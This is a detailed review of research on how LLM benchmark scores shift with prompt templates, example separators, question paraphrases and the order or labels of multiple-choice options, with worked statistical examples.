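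Their most extreme result came from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. One model's accuracy on it ranged from 1% to 99%. A range over thousands of prompts, each scored on 100 questions, depends heavily on rare bad combinations and on luck. The effect of one feature is easier to judge after averaging over all the others. Averaged this way, instruction wording changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points.

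Habba and colleagues also found that a benchmark's original prompt can be unusually favourable. In 35 of 57 MMLU subjects, Mistral-7B's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all the prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues saw the same pattern for Alpaca-13B, another open model, in seven of the ten simple language tasks. A published score from the standard template may therefore overstate how well such a model would do with whatever layout an ordinary user chose.

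### Solved examples and the character between them

An evaluator who uses few-shot examples must choose which ones to include and how to order them. Five examples can be ordered in 120 ways. Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that reordering alone could cause large swings in accuracy, and that the best order for one model often did not work well for another.

A year earlier, Zhao and colleagues had reported shifts of up to 30% from small changes in a prompt's structure. They linked the instability to three biases: models favoured the most common answer among the examples, the answer in the last example, and words that are common in general. Their correction, contextual calibration, replaces the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A", then divides the model's probabilities for the real question by its probabilities for that input. For example, if a model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative"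 0.3 for "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real question, the division yields 0.86 and 1.33, so the corrected answer is "negative". This removes part of the effect of the examples without retraining the model.

Examples can also make a model's scores vary less. In DOVE, adding five examples consistently narrowed the spread, although it stayed above 20 points in every set of questions that Habba and colleagues plotted for this comparison. Bertsch and colleagues found in 2024 that the order of examples mattered much less when a prompt contained hundreds of them.

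Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested an even smaller choice, the character that separates one solved example from the next. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They tested four open models trained to follow instructions, using questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). Each model received the examples and the question together in one user message.

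| Model | Highest MMLU score | Lowest MMLU score | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 40.1% ($) | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.0 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

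The spread for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU comes from the full list of results, because the 23.5 points given in the paper's summary leaves out the score for the dollar sign. The differences on MMLU are far too large to be due to chance, given its roughly 14,000 questions. A larger model isn't necessarily more consistent, since Llama-3.1-70B had the widest spread on CommonsenseQA.

However, a single character can account for most of the spread in scores. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored 69.7% with a line break and between 59.2% and 61.8% with the other characters. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 65.0% with a question mark and at least 79% with every other character. Its scores on MMLU were more evenly spread.

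Su and colleagues write that changing the character can put any model in the lead. For the three smaller models, their full MMLU results support this only if each model can be given a different character. When all three have the same one, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other five, including the line break. An evaluator could therefore put either of those models first by choosing one character for all three, but could put Llama-3.1-8B first only by giving the other two worse prompts.

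GPT-4o's MMLU scores ranged from 33.0% to 78.6%. Su and colleagues had to use a search pattern to extract its answers from written text, so some of that variation could come from answers the pattern missed.

To look for a cause, Su and colleagues used an artificial task in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model must return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. They also measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a language model's next step. The correct key's attention score was 25% higher with a line break between the pairs than with a space. A good separator evidently helps the model find the relevant part of the prompt, but this doesn't explain why some characters work better than others. Familiarity may be one reason, because the line break was by far the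 most common separator in a public training set they examined. But the exclamation mark worked about as well, and it is not among the separators they list for that set.

Naming the separator in the first line of the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score across all 30 characters from 49.7% to 63.9%, and those of the two Llama models by about 3 points each. On CommonsenseQA, the Llama models gained more than 25 points, but the new line also identified the questions as multiple-choice, which may explain part of the gain. The MMLU spread fell from 25.0 to 15.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 16 to 18 points for the Llama models. Using a line break or an exclamation mark as the separator is a simpler remedy, although the choice between them still changed Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by more than 12 points.

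### Single questions and the average

Changing the prompt template can alter many of a model's answers while leaving its average score almost the same. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times under each of four prompts. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question."

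GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often after the polite prompt than after the command, and another 63 points less often. These differences are about nine standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, even though they were picked from 198 questions. But neither tone reliably raises overall scores. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right in most of its attempts was only 4 points higher with the command, and that difference was not statistically significant. On the same measure, GPT-4o mini did significantly better with the polite prompt, by 6.6 points.

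Changing the prompt raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others, so the effects mostly cancel in the average score. If a change of wording moved the accuracy on each question by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 198 questions would typically move by 15/√198, or about 1.1 points.

The swings on single questions were probably larger because Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most probable token. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49. If a change of wording swapped these probabilities, the model would go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. At temperature 1, the same change would lower the chance of a correct answer by only 2 percentage points. A 60-point swing may therefore reflect a very small change in the model's probabilities.

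They also tested the effect of removing an instruction to reply in the form "The correct answer is", followed by the answer. Without it, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, but the share answered correctly in most attempts changed by only 1.5 points for either model. The instruction either made the models more consistent or made their replies easier to mark.

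Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, gives a way to measure how much sensitivity an average hides. For each question, take the gap between the model's best and worst results over all templates, and average these gaps to get the local span. The global span is the gap in average accuracy between the best and worst templates. The hidden share is

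1 − global span / local span.

Suppose a test has two questions, and a model answers the first correctly only under template A and the second only under template B. The model scores 50% with either template, so the global span is zero, but the local span is 100 points and the hidden share is 100%. Across 11 test sets and four small models, the hidden share averaged 54%. It ranged from 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question, to more than 70% on some tests of logical inference and word meaning.

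Habba and colleagues found some questions that a model answered correctly under every prompt and others that it always got wrong. A benchmark average can therefore be steady enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but a model's answer to a single prompt is still weak evidence of whether it knows a particular fact.

### What has changed in newer models

Models trained to follow instructions still show these effects. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in one such model, and Su and colleagues found them in all four they tested. Increasing a model's size does not remove the effects either. Cao and colleagues measured a standard deviation across prompts of 13.3 points for the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 15.6 points for the one with 70 billion.

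Most tests now use zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, so the choice and order of examples and the character that separates them no longer affect most scores. The wording and layout of the instruction can still affect scores, but newer evidence suggests that the effects on averages are small. GPT-4o got similar total scores with polite and commanding prompts, and Epoch AI could not distinguish the 6-point range it found for the reasoning model gpt-oss from chance.

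Most of the evidence on reasoning models comes from that comparison, because the experiments with separators, paraphrases and repeated questions did not include any. Reasoning models write a long passage between the prompt and the final answer, which may weaken the influence of the prompt's last few characters on the answer. It is unknown whether they still show 60-point swings on single questions, but an experiment like that of Meincke and colleagues, with 100 attempts per question, could settle it.

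### Training models to ignore the template

Training a model on many templates can fail to teach it to ignore the differences between them. Su and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on a public set of instructions, replacing the usual line break with random characters. After ordinary training with the line break, the model's MMLU score varied by 1.2 points across the 30 separators. After training with random characters, it varied by 2.2 points and was about 2 points lower on average.

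After ordinary training, this 3-billion-parameter model scored about 57% on MMLU with every separator, while Llama-3.1-8B, without that training, averaged 40%. On CommonsenseQA, the scores were about 74% and 30%. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why the larger model scored so much lower. More probably, it handled prompts poorly when the examples and the question were in one message, and further training made the smaller model better at handling such prompts. Su and colleagues do not give the smaller model's scores before training, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

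Sadrieh trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets with several human-written templates each, and tested them on types of task not included in the training. Mixing the templates gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make answers to the same question more consistent. Two more elaborate methods penalised a model for producing different outputs or internal representations when the same question came in different templates, but their benefits did not extend to the new tasks.

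One reason may be that different templates change a model's parameters in conflicting ways during training. Each training step calculates a gradient, a list of how to adjust each parameter to improve the answer. In one of the Llama models, at least two templates produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, deals with these conflicts one parameter at a time. It discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments from each template, finds whether the positive or negative adjustments have the larger total, and averages only the adjustments with that sign. If the adjustments from three templates are +3, +1 and −2, ordinary averaging gives +0.67, while Prompt-TIES gives +2. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards adjustments at random.

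The two methods nearly halved the variance in a model's results on the same question, with little loss of accuracy. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, therefore fell by a little less than 30%. This result holds for the two smallest models, in which Sadrieh adjusted every parameter. The 8-billion-parameter models, trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, which takes less computation, did not show the same clear advantage. The tests covered inference, word meaning and common sense, so we don't know whether such training would also make a model's answers to factual questions more consistent.

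## Experiments that reword the question

People who use chatbots word the same question in many different ways and make typing mistakes. In 2026, several groups of researchers therefore edited the questions in well-known benchmarks and measured how much the scores changed. Their results are harder to interpret than those from experiments that only changed the layout, such as by moving a colon or changing a separator, because rewording a question can change its meaning and possibly its correct answer.

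### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study revised in October, applied 15 edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, ARC, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). Six edits damage words or spacing by adding typing errors, deleting common short words such as "of", merging words, splitting words, putting spaces around punctuation, or inserting runs of extra spaces. Three pad both ends of the text with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Three add context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The last three paraphrase the question, one by changing its vocabulary, one by changing its sentence structure and one without fixed rules.

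The researchers counted an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained all the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits and found five damaged questions (0.2%). These edits had typically broken a phrase such as "greater than" or removed a small word that linked two quantities. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and three people rated about 98% of them 4 or 5 out of 5.

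The 99.8% figure may be too high. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 94% of the examples they judged. It almost never reported damage, so most of the disagreements were probably cases where people saw damage and GPT-5 did not. If 6% of questions became unanswerable and a model's accuracy on them fell from 79% to the 25% expected from guessing, its score would drop by about 3 points even if the model were not sensitive to wording.

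The main experiment tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows how many points five of the eight models lost to the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The last column averages the four groups.

| Model | Original accuracy | Damaged words or spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average largest drop |
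|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Damaging the text lowered both commercial models' scores more than any other group of edits did, but the damage was heavy. The software gave each word a 50% chance of being mistyped, and the spacing edit inserted up to ten spaces after about one character in ten. Few people type this badly, so the average drops reflect the models' resistance to severe noise more than their sensitivity to the ordinary ways people phrase a question.

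Paraphrasing the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points and the six open models' scores by at most 1.2 points when the prompt contained no solved examples. All three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's score. GPT-5's score fell more, by 4.6 to 5.7 points. Resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for its largest loss, so one or two benchmarks may account for most of that loss.

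Llama 3.1 8B's large losses from padding probably have little to do with knowledge. With quotation marks around the text and solved examples in the prompt, it scored 10.7%, well below chance. Romanou and colleagues asked for the final letter between two tags and used a filter that read only what was there, so many replies probably had no answer between the tags. Something similar happened on a programming test, where models copied split words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs no longer ran.

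A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, where a case is one edit on one benchmark. That figure counts every change of order, however small. To measure the size of the changes, Romanou and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the number of places model i moves and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

If two neighbours in a ranking of six models swap places, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.94. With solved examples in the prompt, 12 of the 15 edits had an average correlation of at least 0.90, equivalent to fewer than two such swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking more. Without solved examples, the correlations for these two edits were 0.67 and 0.63, about the same as if the first model had fallen to fourth. Most edits therefore reordered models with similar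 scores, such as the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which were originally 1.7 points apart.

Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of small edits to a question. Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typing errors, missing short words or extra spaces. These edits lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points when it answered directly and by 2.4 when it reasoned first. They also made the written reasoning slightly worse, as rated by GPT-5. Both drops in accuracy are smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points that Claude lost with the same three edits in the main experiment. This may be partly because the reasoning analysis left out questions for which a program could not extract an answer. The analysis also seems to have weighted every question equally, so larger benchmarks counted for more.

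### Separating item difficulty from prompt sensitivity

A model's marks vary because some questions are harder than others and because some wordings are harder than others. *Brittlebench* separates the two. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 if it does not. The variance of all these marks is the sum of two parts:

Var(Y) = Varᵢ(average of Yᵢⱼ over wordings) + average over questions of Varⱼ(Yᵢⱼ).

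The first part is item difficulty, which is how much average accuracy varies between questions. The second is prompt sensitivity, which is how much the score on the same question varies with its wording.

Suppose a test has four questions in five wordings each, and a model answers them correctly 5, 5, 3 and 0 times. Its accuracy is 13/20 = 0.65, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

| Question | Correct wordings | Accuracy | Squared distance from 0.65 | Variance across wordings |
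|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.0025 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.4225 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 0.1675 | 0.06 |

Item difficulty accounts for 0.1675 of the total variance of 0.2275. Prompt sensitivity accounts for the other 0.06, so 26% of the variance comes from wording. All of that 26% comes from the third kind of question, because answers to the other two kinds are always right or always wrong.

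In the real data, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because each model answered each version only once. If a model had a 60% chance of answering the third question correctly however it was worded, it would often get three of five versions right, and the calculation would count that random variation as an effect of wording. Asking each version several times would separate the effect of wording from chance.

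The share of variance attributed to wording also rises when researchers choose harsher edits or when models guess. If a model made a new random guess among four options for every version, it would have the same chance of being right on every question. With 16 versions of each question, the calculation would then attribute about 94% of the variance to wording. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models have become about equally competent on these tests and now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. On a test as hard as GPQA, however, a good part of the share could come from guessing.

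### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of vocabulary. It tested 23 models on three benchmarks, each in its original form, with synonyms in place of many words, and with rearranged sentences. An open Llama model chose the synonyms. For the rearranged version, a grammar program found sentences that allowed a particular change, such as from active to passive, and the Llama model rewrote them.

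On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage. Synonyms lowered the score for word overlap with the correct answer by an average of 3.4 points, and changes to sentence structure lowered it by 2.7. On AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions scored out of 50, synonyms lowered the score by 1.3 points and changes to sentence structure by 0.5. Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

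An example from Kostić and colleagues' own paper casts doubt on this for MMLU. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewording changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, and knowing those names is part of what the question tests. A psychology student might hesitate over the new version too. The researchers instructed the Llama model to keep specialist terms, but it evidently did not always do so, and they do not report a human check of the results.

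Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that size does not make a model more robust. Much the same pattern would appear if the synonyms had made some questions faulty. Suppose they made 16% of questions unanswerable, so that every model had to guess and got 25% of those right. GPT-OSS-120B, which started at 86.1%, would lose 0.16 × (86.1 − 25), or 9.8 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 58.0%, would lose 5.3 points, and Llama 3.2 1B, which started at 25.7%, would lose almost nothing. The actual losses were 9.7, 7.0 and 0.9 points. Sensitivity to vocabulary could also produce losses like these, so the figures can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

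The results for vocabulary paraphrases in *Brittlebench* suggest that the quality of the synonyms affects how much scores fall. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.1 points, and none of the six open models lost more than 0.9 without solved examples. GPT-4o wrote these paraphrases of the questions, and human raters approved nearly all of the sample they saw.

Although the MMLU scores fell, the order of the models hardly changed. Kostić and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. It was 0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with rearranged sentences. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so 0.98 means only two or three pairs reversed order. On AMEGA, τ was 0.89 with synonyms and 0.87 with rearranged sentences, which means about 15 pairs reversed order in each case, but that benchmark has only 20 clinical cases and many scores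 were close together.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more carefully. GPT-4.1 mini wrote several versions of each question, and two automatic checks removed those whose meaning had changed. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, had exactly the same meaning. The study tested 13 models on questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and two mathematics benchmarks. The models wrote their answers instead of choosing from options, so there were no option names to change.

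Average accuracy over all the wordings was close to accuracy on the original questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 went from 38.3% to 37.4% and GPT-4o from 19.8% to 17.4%. On TruthfulQA, some models lost up to 4 points and others gained up to 3. Losses were more consistent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. Some of those losses may come from the few paraphrases that changed the problem. Scoring each question by its most common result across wordings usually recovered most of the loss. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 94.0% on the original problems, 89.7% on average over all wordings, and 93.6% by majority result, so it mostly failed on isolated wordings of problems it could usually solve.

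Marks on individual questions changed more than these averages, as they did in the experiments with templates. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, the mark on the original question differed from the most common mark across wordings for 21.8% of questions, while accuracy changed by 2.3 points. Faghih and colleagues marked abstentions separately from wrong answers. GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% of the original questions and on 6.8% by the most common mark, so at most 15.9% of questions can have moved into or out of the correct group, and at least 5.9% must have changed between a wrong answer and no answer.

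### Requiring success on every wording

Another way to measure sensitivity is to give credit only if the model answers every version of a question correctly. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM, applied this rule to eight open models, using 500 questions from each of MMLU, GSM8K and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. One language model reworded the questions, a second discarded versions that would lead to a different answer, and a third marked the replies. On average, about 20 rewordings per question passed the check. Some were polite, some addressed a chef or a detective, and some looked like a computer program.

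Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It scored 38.2% when it had to answer every wording of a problem correctly and 99.2% when answering any one wording correctly was enough. The gap between these two scores averaged 74.7 points across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Thakur and colleagues infer that a score from one wording is not a stable estimate of what a model can do.

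A model can score low on the strict measure even if it is highly reliable on each wording. If it has a probability q of answering any wording correctly, and its errors are independent, it will answer all k wordings correctly with probability qᵏ. For the original and 20 rewordings, k is 21. A model that is right 95% of the time would then answer every version correctly for only 34% of the questions (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34). At 99% accuracy, it would do so for 81%, and at 90%, for only 11%. If Phi-4 kept its original accuracy of 93.4% on every wording, independent errors would give it a strict score of 24%. Its actual score of 38.2% is higher because real errors cluster on difficult questions.

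The lenient measure has the opposite weakness, because a program that guessed at random among four options would be right at least once in 21 attempts on 99.8% of questions. The eight models scored between 89.6% and 97.0% on MMLU by this measure, so their scores are almost no evidence of what they know. Both measures also depend on the number of wordings, which ranged from 3 to 92 per question.

Faulty rewordings also have a large effect on the strict score. If 2% of the rewordings that the checking model passed were faulty, a question with 20 rewordings would have a 33% chance of including at least one faulty one, and a perfect model could score only about 67%. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the rewordings or the marks. When they replaced the models that did the checking and marking, the average share of questions that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to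 36.2%, but the order of the tested models from most to least fragile stayed nearly the same.

Some types of edit, such as removing content or adding ambiguity, also risk changing the problem itself. The most harmful type, which breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions, turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. In the published example, about the thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. The example is abridged, and the part shown gives none of the books' measurements, so readers can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the rewording left out necessary information.

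This study may also have had problems running the models. Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on the original GSM8K problems here but 93.2% in Faghih and colleagues' study. Both studies used samples of the same benchmark, and choosing different problems could not produce a 45-point gap. Qwen3-8B's replies may have been cut short, or the marking model may have misread them. Either fault could make its scores change from one wording to another for reasons unrelated to the question.

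Some of the sensitivity is probably real, because adding white space turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and white space can't change what a question means. The number of questions affected by one rewording is also easier to interpret than the strict score. At least one rewording changed the mark on 67.2% of questions. A single rewording chosen at random would have revealed 30% of those cases, or about a fifth of all questions.

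Thakur and colleagues also claim that the best models are the ones whose scores depend most on wording, because strong models lost more correct answers than they gained and weak models often did the reverse. But a strong model has more correct answers to lose. Let p be the original accuracy, a the share of correct answers that some rewording breaks, and b the share of wrong answers that some rewording repairs. The net loss is

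ap − b(1 − p) = (a + b)p − b,

which rises in a straight line with accuracy even if a and b are the same for every model. With both at 0.6, a model with 90% accuracy has a net loss of 48 points, and one with 30% has a net gain of 24.

However, the stronger models were less sensitive to wording when losses are measured as a share of each model's correct answers. On MMLU, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest original score and lost 71% of its correct answers to at least one rewording, while Granite-34B-Code had the lowest score and lost 88%. On GSM8K, Phi-4 lost 59% and Granite-34B-Code lost 97%.

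### Consistency in the newest models

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a generation old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent ones on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that require the same skill. A variant may rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture. Some variants have a different correct answer from the original, so they test a little more than wording.

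Each model tried every prompt six times. The researchers calculated the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six would all be correct. This chance is 1 if all six were correct, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and zero otherwise. They then multiplied the results for the four prompts in a family to get the chance of succeeding on all 16 attempts. The table compares the average of this product with the value expected if errors were independent.

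| Model | Correct on one attempt | All four attempts at one prompt | All 16 attempts in a family | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

These five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but the average for whole families was 86%. If errors had been independent, family scores would have been much lower, so the failures were concentrated on a few prompts. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost only 0.3 points when it had to answer the same prompt correctly four times, so it nearly always failed the same prompts. Its wrong answers amounted to about 12 of the 544 prompts, enough to lower its family score by 7.6 points.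 Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

The variants themselves may explain many of the failures. At least two models failed in 122 of the families, and in 83 of those a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. If different models fail the same variant, that variant is probably harder than the others, perhaps because one object partly hides another. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be for a typical set of easy questions.

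Reasoning made a much bigger difference here than it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Reversing a string of letters, for example, is easier one step at a time, and because a family score requires 16 successes, a small improvement on each attempt raises it a great deal. Few of the prompts test factual recall, so it is unclear whether more reasoning would make answers to differently worded factual questions as consistent.

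## Experiments that change the answer options

A multiple-choice prompt contains the correct answer and several wrong ones. This makes marking easy, but a model can gain marks by guessing, ruling options out, or picking up on features of the options that are unrelated to the question. An evaluator can also change the options' labels and order without changing what the question means.

### Guessing with four options and with ten

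Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses at random among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/k.

A model that knows 60% of the answers would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. The formula can be rearranged to calculate the share of answers known from the accuracy, s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k). It treats each answer as either known or guessed at random from all the options. A model that can only rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of being right, so under the formula it would appear to know the answers to a third of such questions.

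More options also reduce the role of luck. If a model knows 60% of the answers on a 198-question test and guesses the rest, guessing alone gives its score a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points with four options and 1.3 with ten.

In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor to MMLU. It has 12,032 questions, 83% of which have ten options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and experts removed any that turned out to be correct. Across 24 prompt styles, scores varied by 4% to 5% on MMLU but only about 2% on MMLU-Pro. The extra options may not be the only reason for the smaller variation, because Wang and colleagues also discarded 5,886 easy questions, corrected errors and added harder questions from other sources.

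The same changes made the test much harder. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. By the formula, a score of 87.4% with four options corresponds to knowing 83.2% of the answers, which would give a score of 84.9% with ten options. Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain only about 2.5 points of the 14.8-point difference.

The quality of the wrong options also affects scores. Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, kept MMLU's questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong options with ones written by a Llama model they had trained for the task. The accuracy of 21 open models fell by about 5 points on average. Some of that loss may come from faulty options, since the Llama model sometimes wrote false statements for questions whose correct answer was "all of these", which made that answer wrong.

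### Preferences among the options

Models don't always spread their guesses evenly across the answer letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested LLaMA-30B on 1,000 MMLU questions for which A, B, C and D were each correct 250 times. The model chose A for 34.6% of the questions and D for 15.8%.

Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter to find out how much a model's preference for particular letters could change its score. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on 11 open models in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' results for LLaMA-30B and GPT-3.5, and Alzahrani and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B and Yi-34B.

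| Model | Usual order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% | 73.3% |

When every correct answer is placed at A, Llama-2-7B slightly outscores Yi-34B, although it trails by more than 31 points in the usual order. But all four models' average scores over the four positions are close to their usual scores, because MMLU spreads its correct answers across the letters. On a test with a balanced answer key, a model that favors one letter gains about as many marks as it loses. This preference does more harm when the key is uneven, or when someone wants to know whether a model can answer a particular question.

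Rankings can still change. Alzahrani and colleagues saw models move by up to eight places when they replaced the answer letters with rare symbols, fixed the position of the correct answer or changed the scoring rule. Shuffling the options moved Yi-6B from third to ninth among 11 models, but that test used only about 300 questions from three MMLU subjects, and most of the models scored within a few points of each other. Removing the subject from the instruction, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly affected the ranking.

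The order of the options can change a model's answers even when the correct option stays in place. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) describes a test in which D was always correct and only the first two options, both wrong, swapped places. The swap significantly changed the models' answers and affected GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4.

### Measuring the effect of reordering

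The largest published score changes come from choosing the order of the answer options separately for each question. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to look for the order that helped the model most on each question and the order that hurt it most. The gap between the two scores ranged from 13.1 points, for GPT-4 on logical deduction, to 74.1 points, for InstructGPT on the same test.

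The gap between the best and worst orders measures how many questions a model can get right or wrong depending on the order of the options. GPT-4, for example, scored 27% on abstract algebra with the worst orders and 80% with the best, so the order determined whether it answered about half of the questions correctly. An ordinary test would not produce such a gap, because nobody chooses the order of each question's options to help or hurt one model's score. Even random guessing would produce a gap of nearly 100 points if the model guessed again for each of the 24 possible orders of four options.

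Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters mainly when a model is uncertain between two or three options. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. One question that affected both models asked what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". Placing the two strongest options first and last tended to increase the effect, and placing them side by side tended to reduce it.

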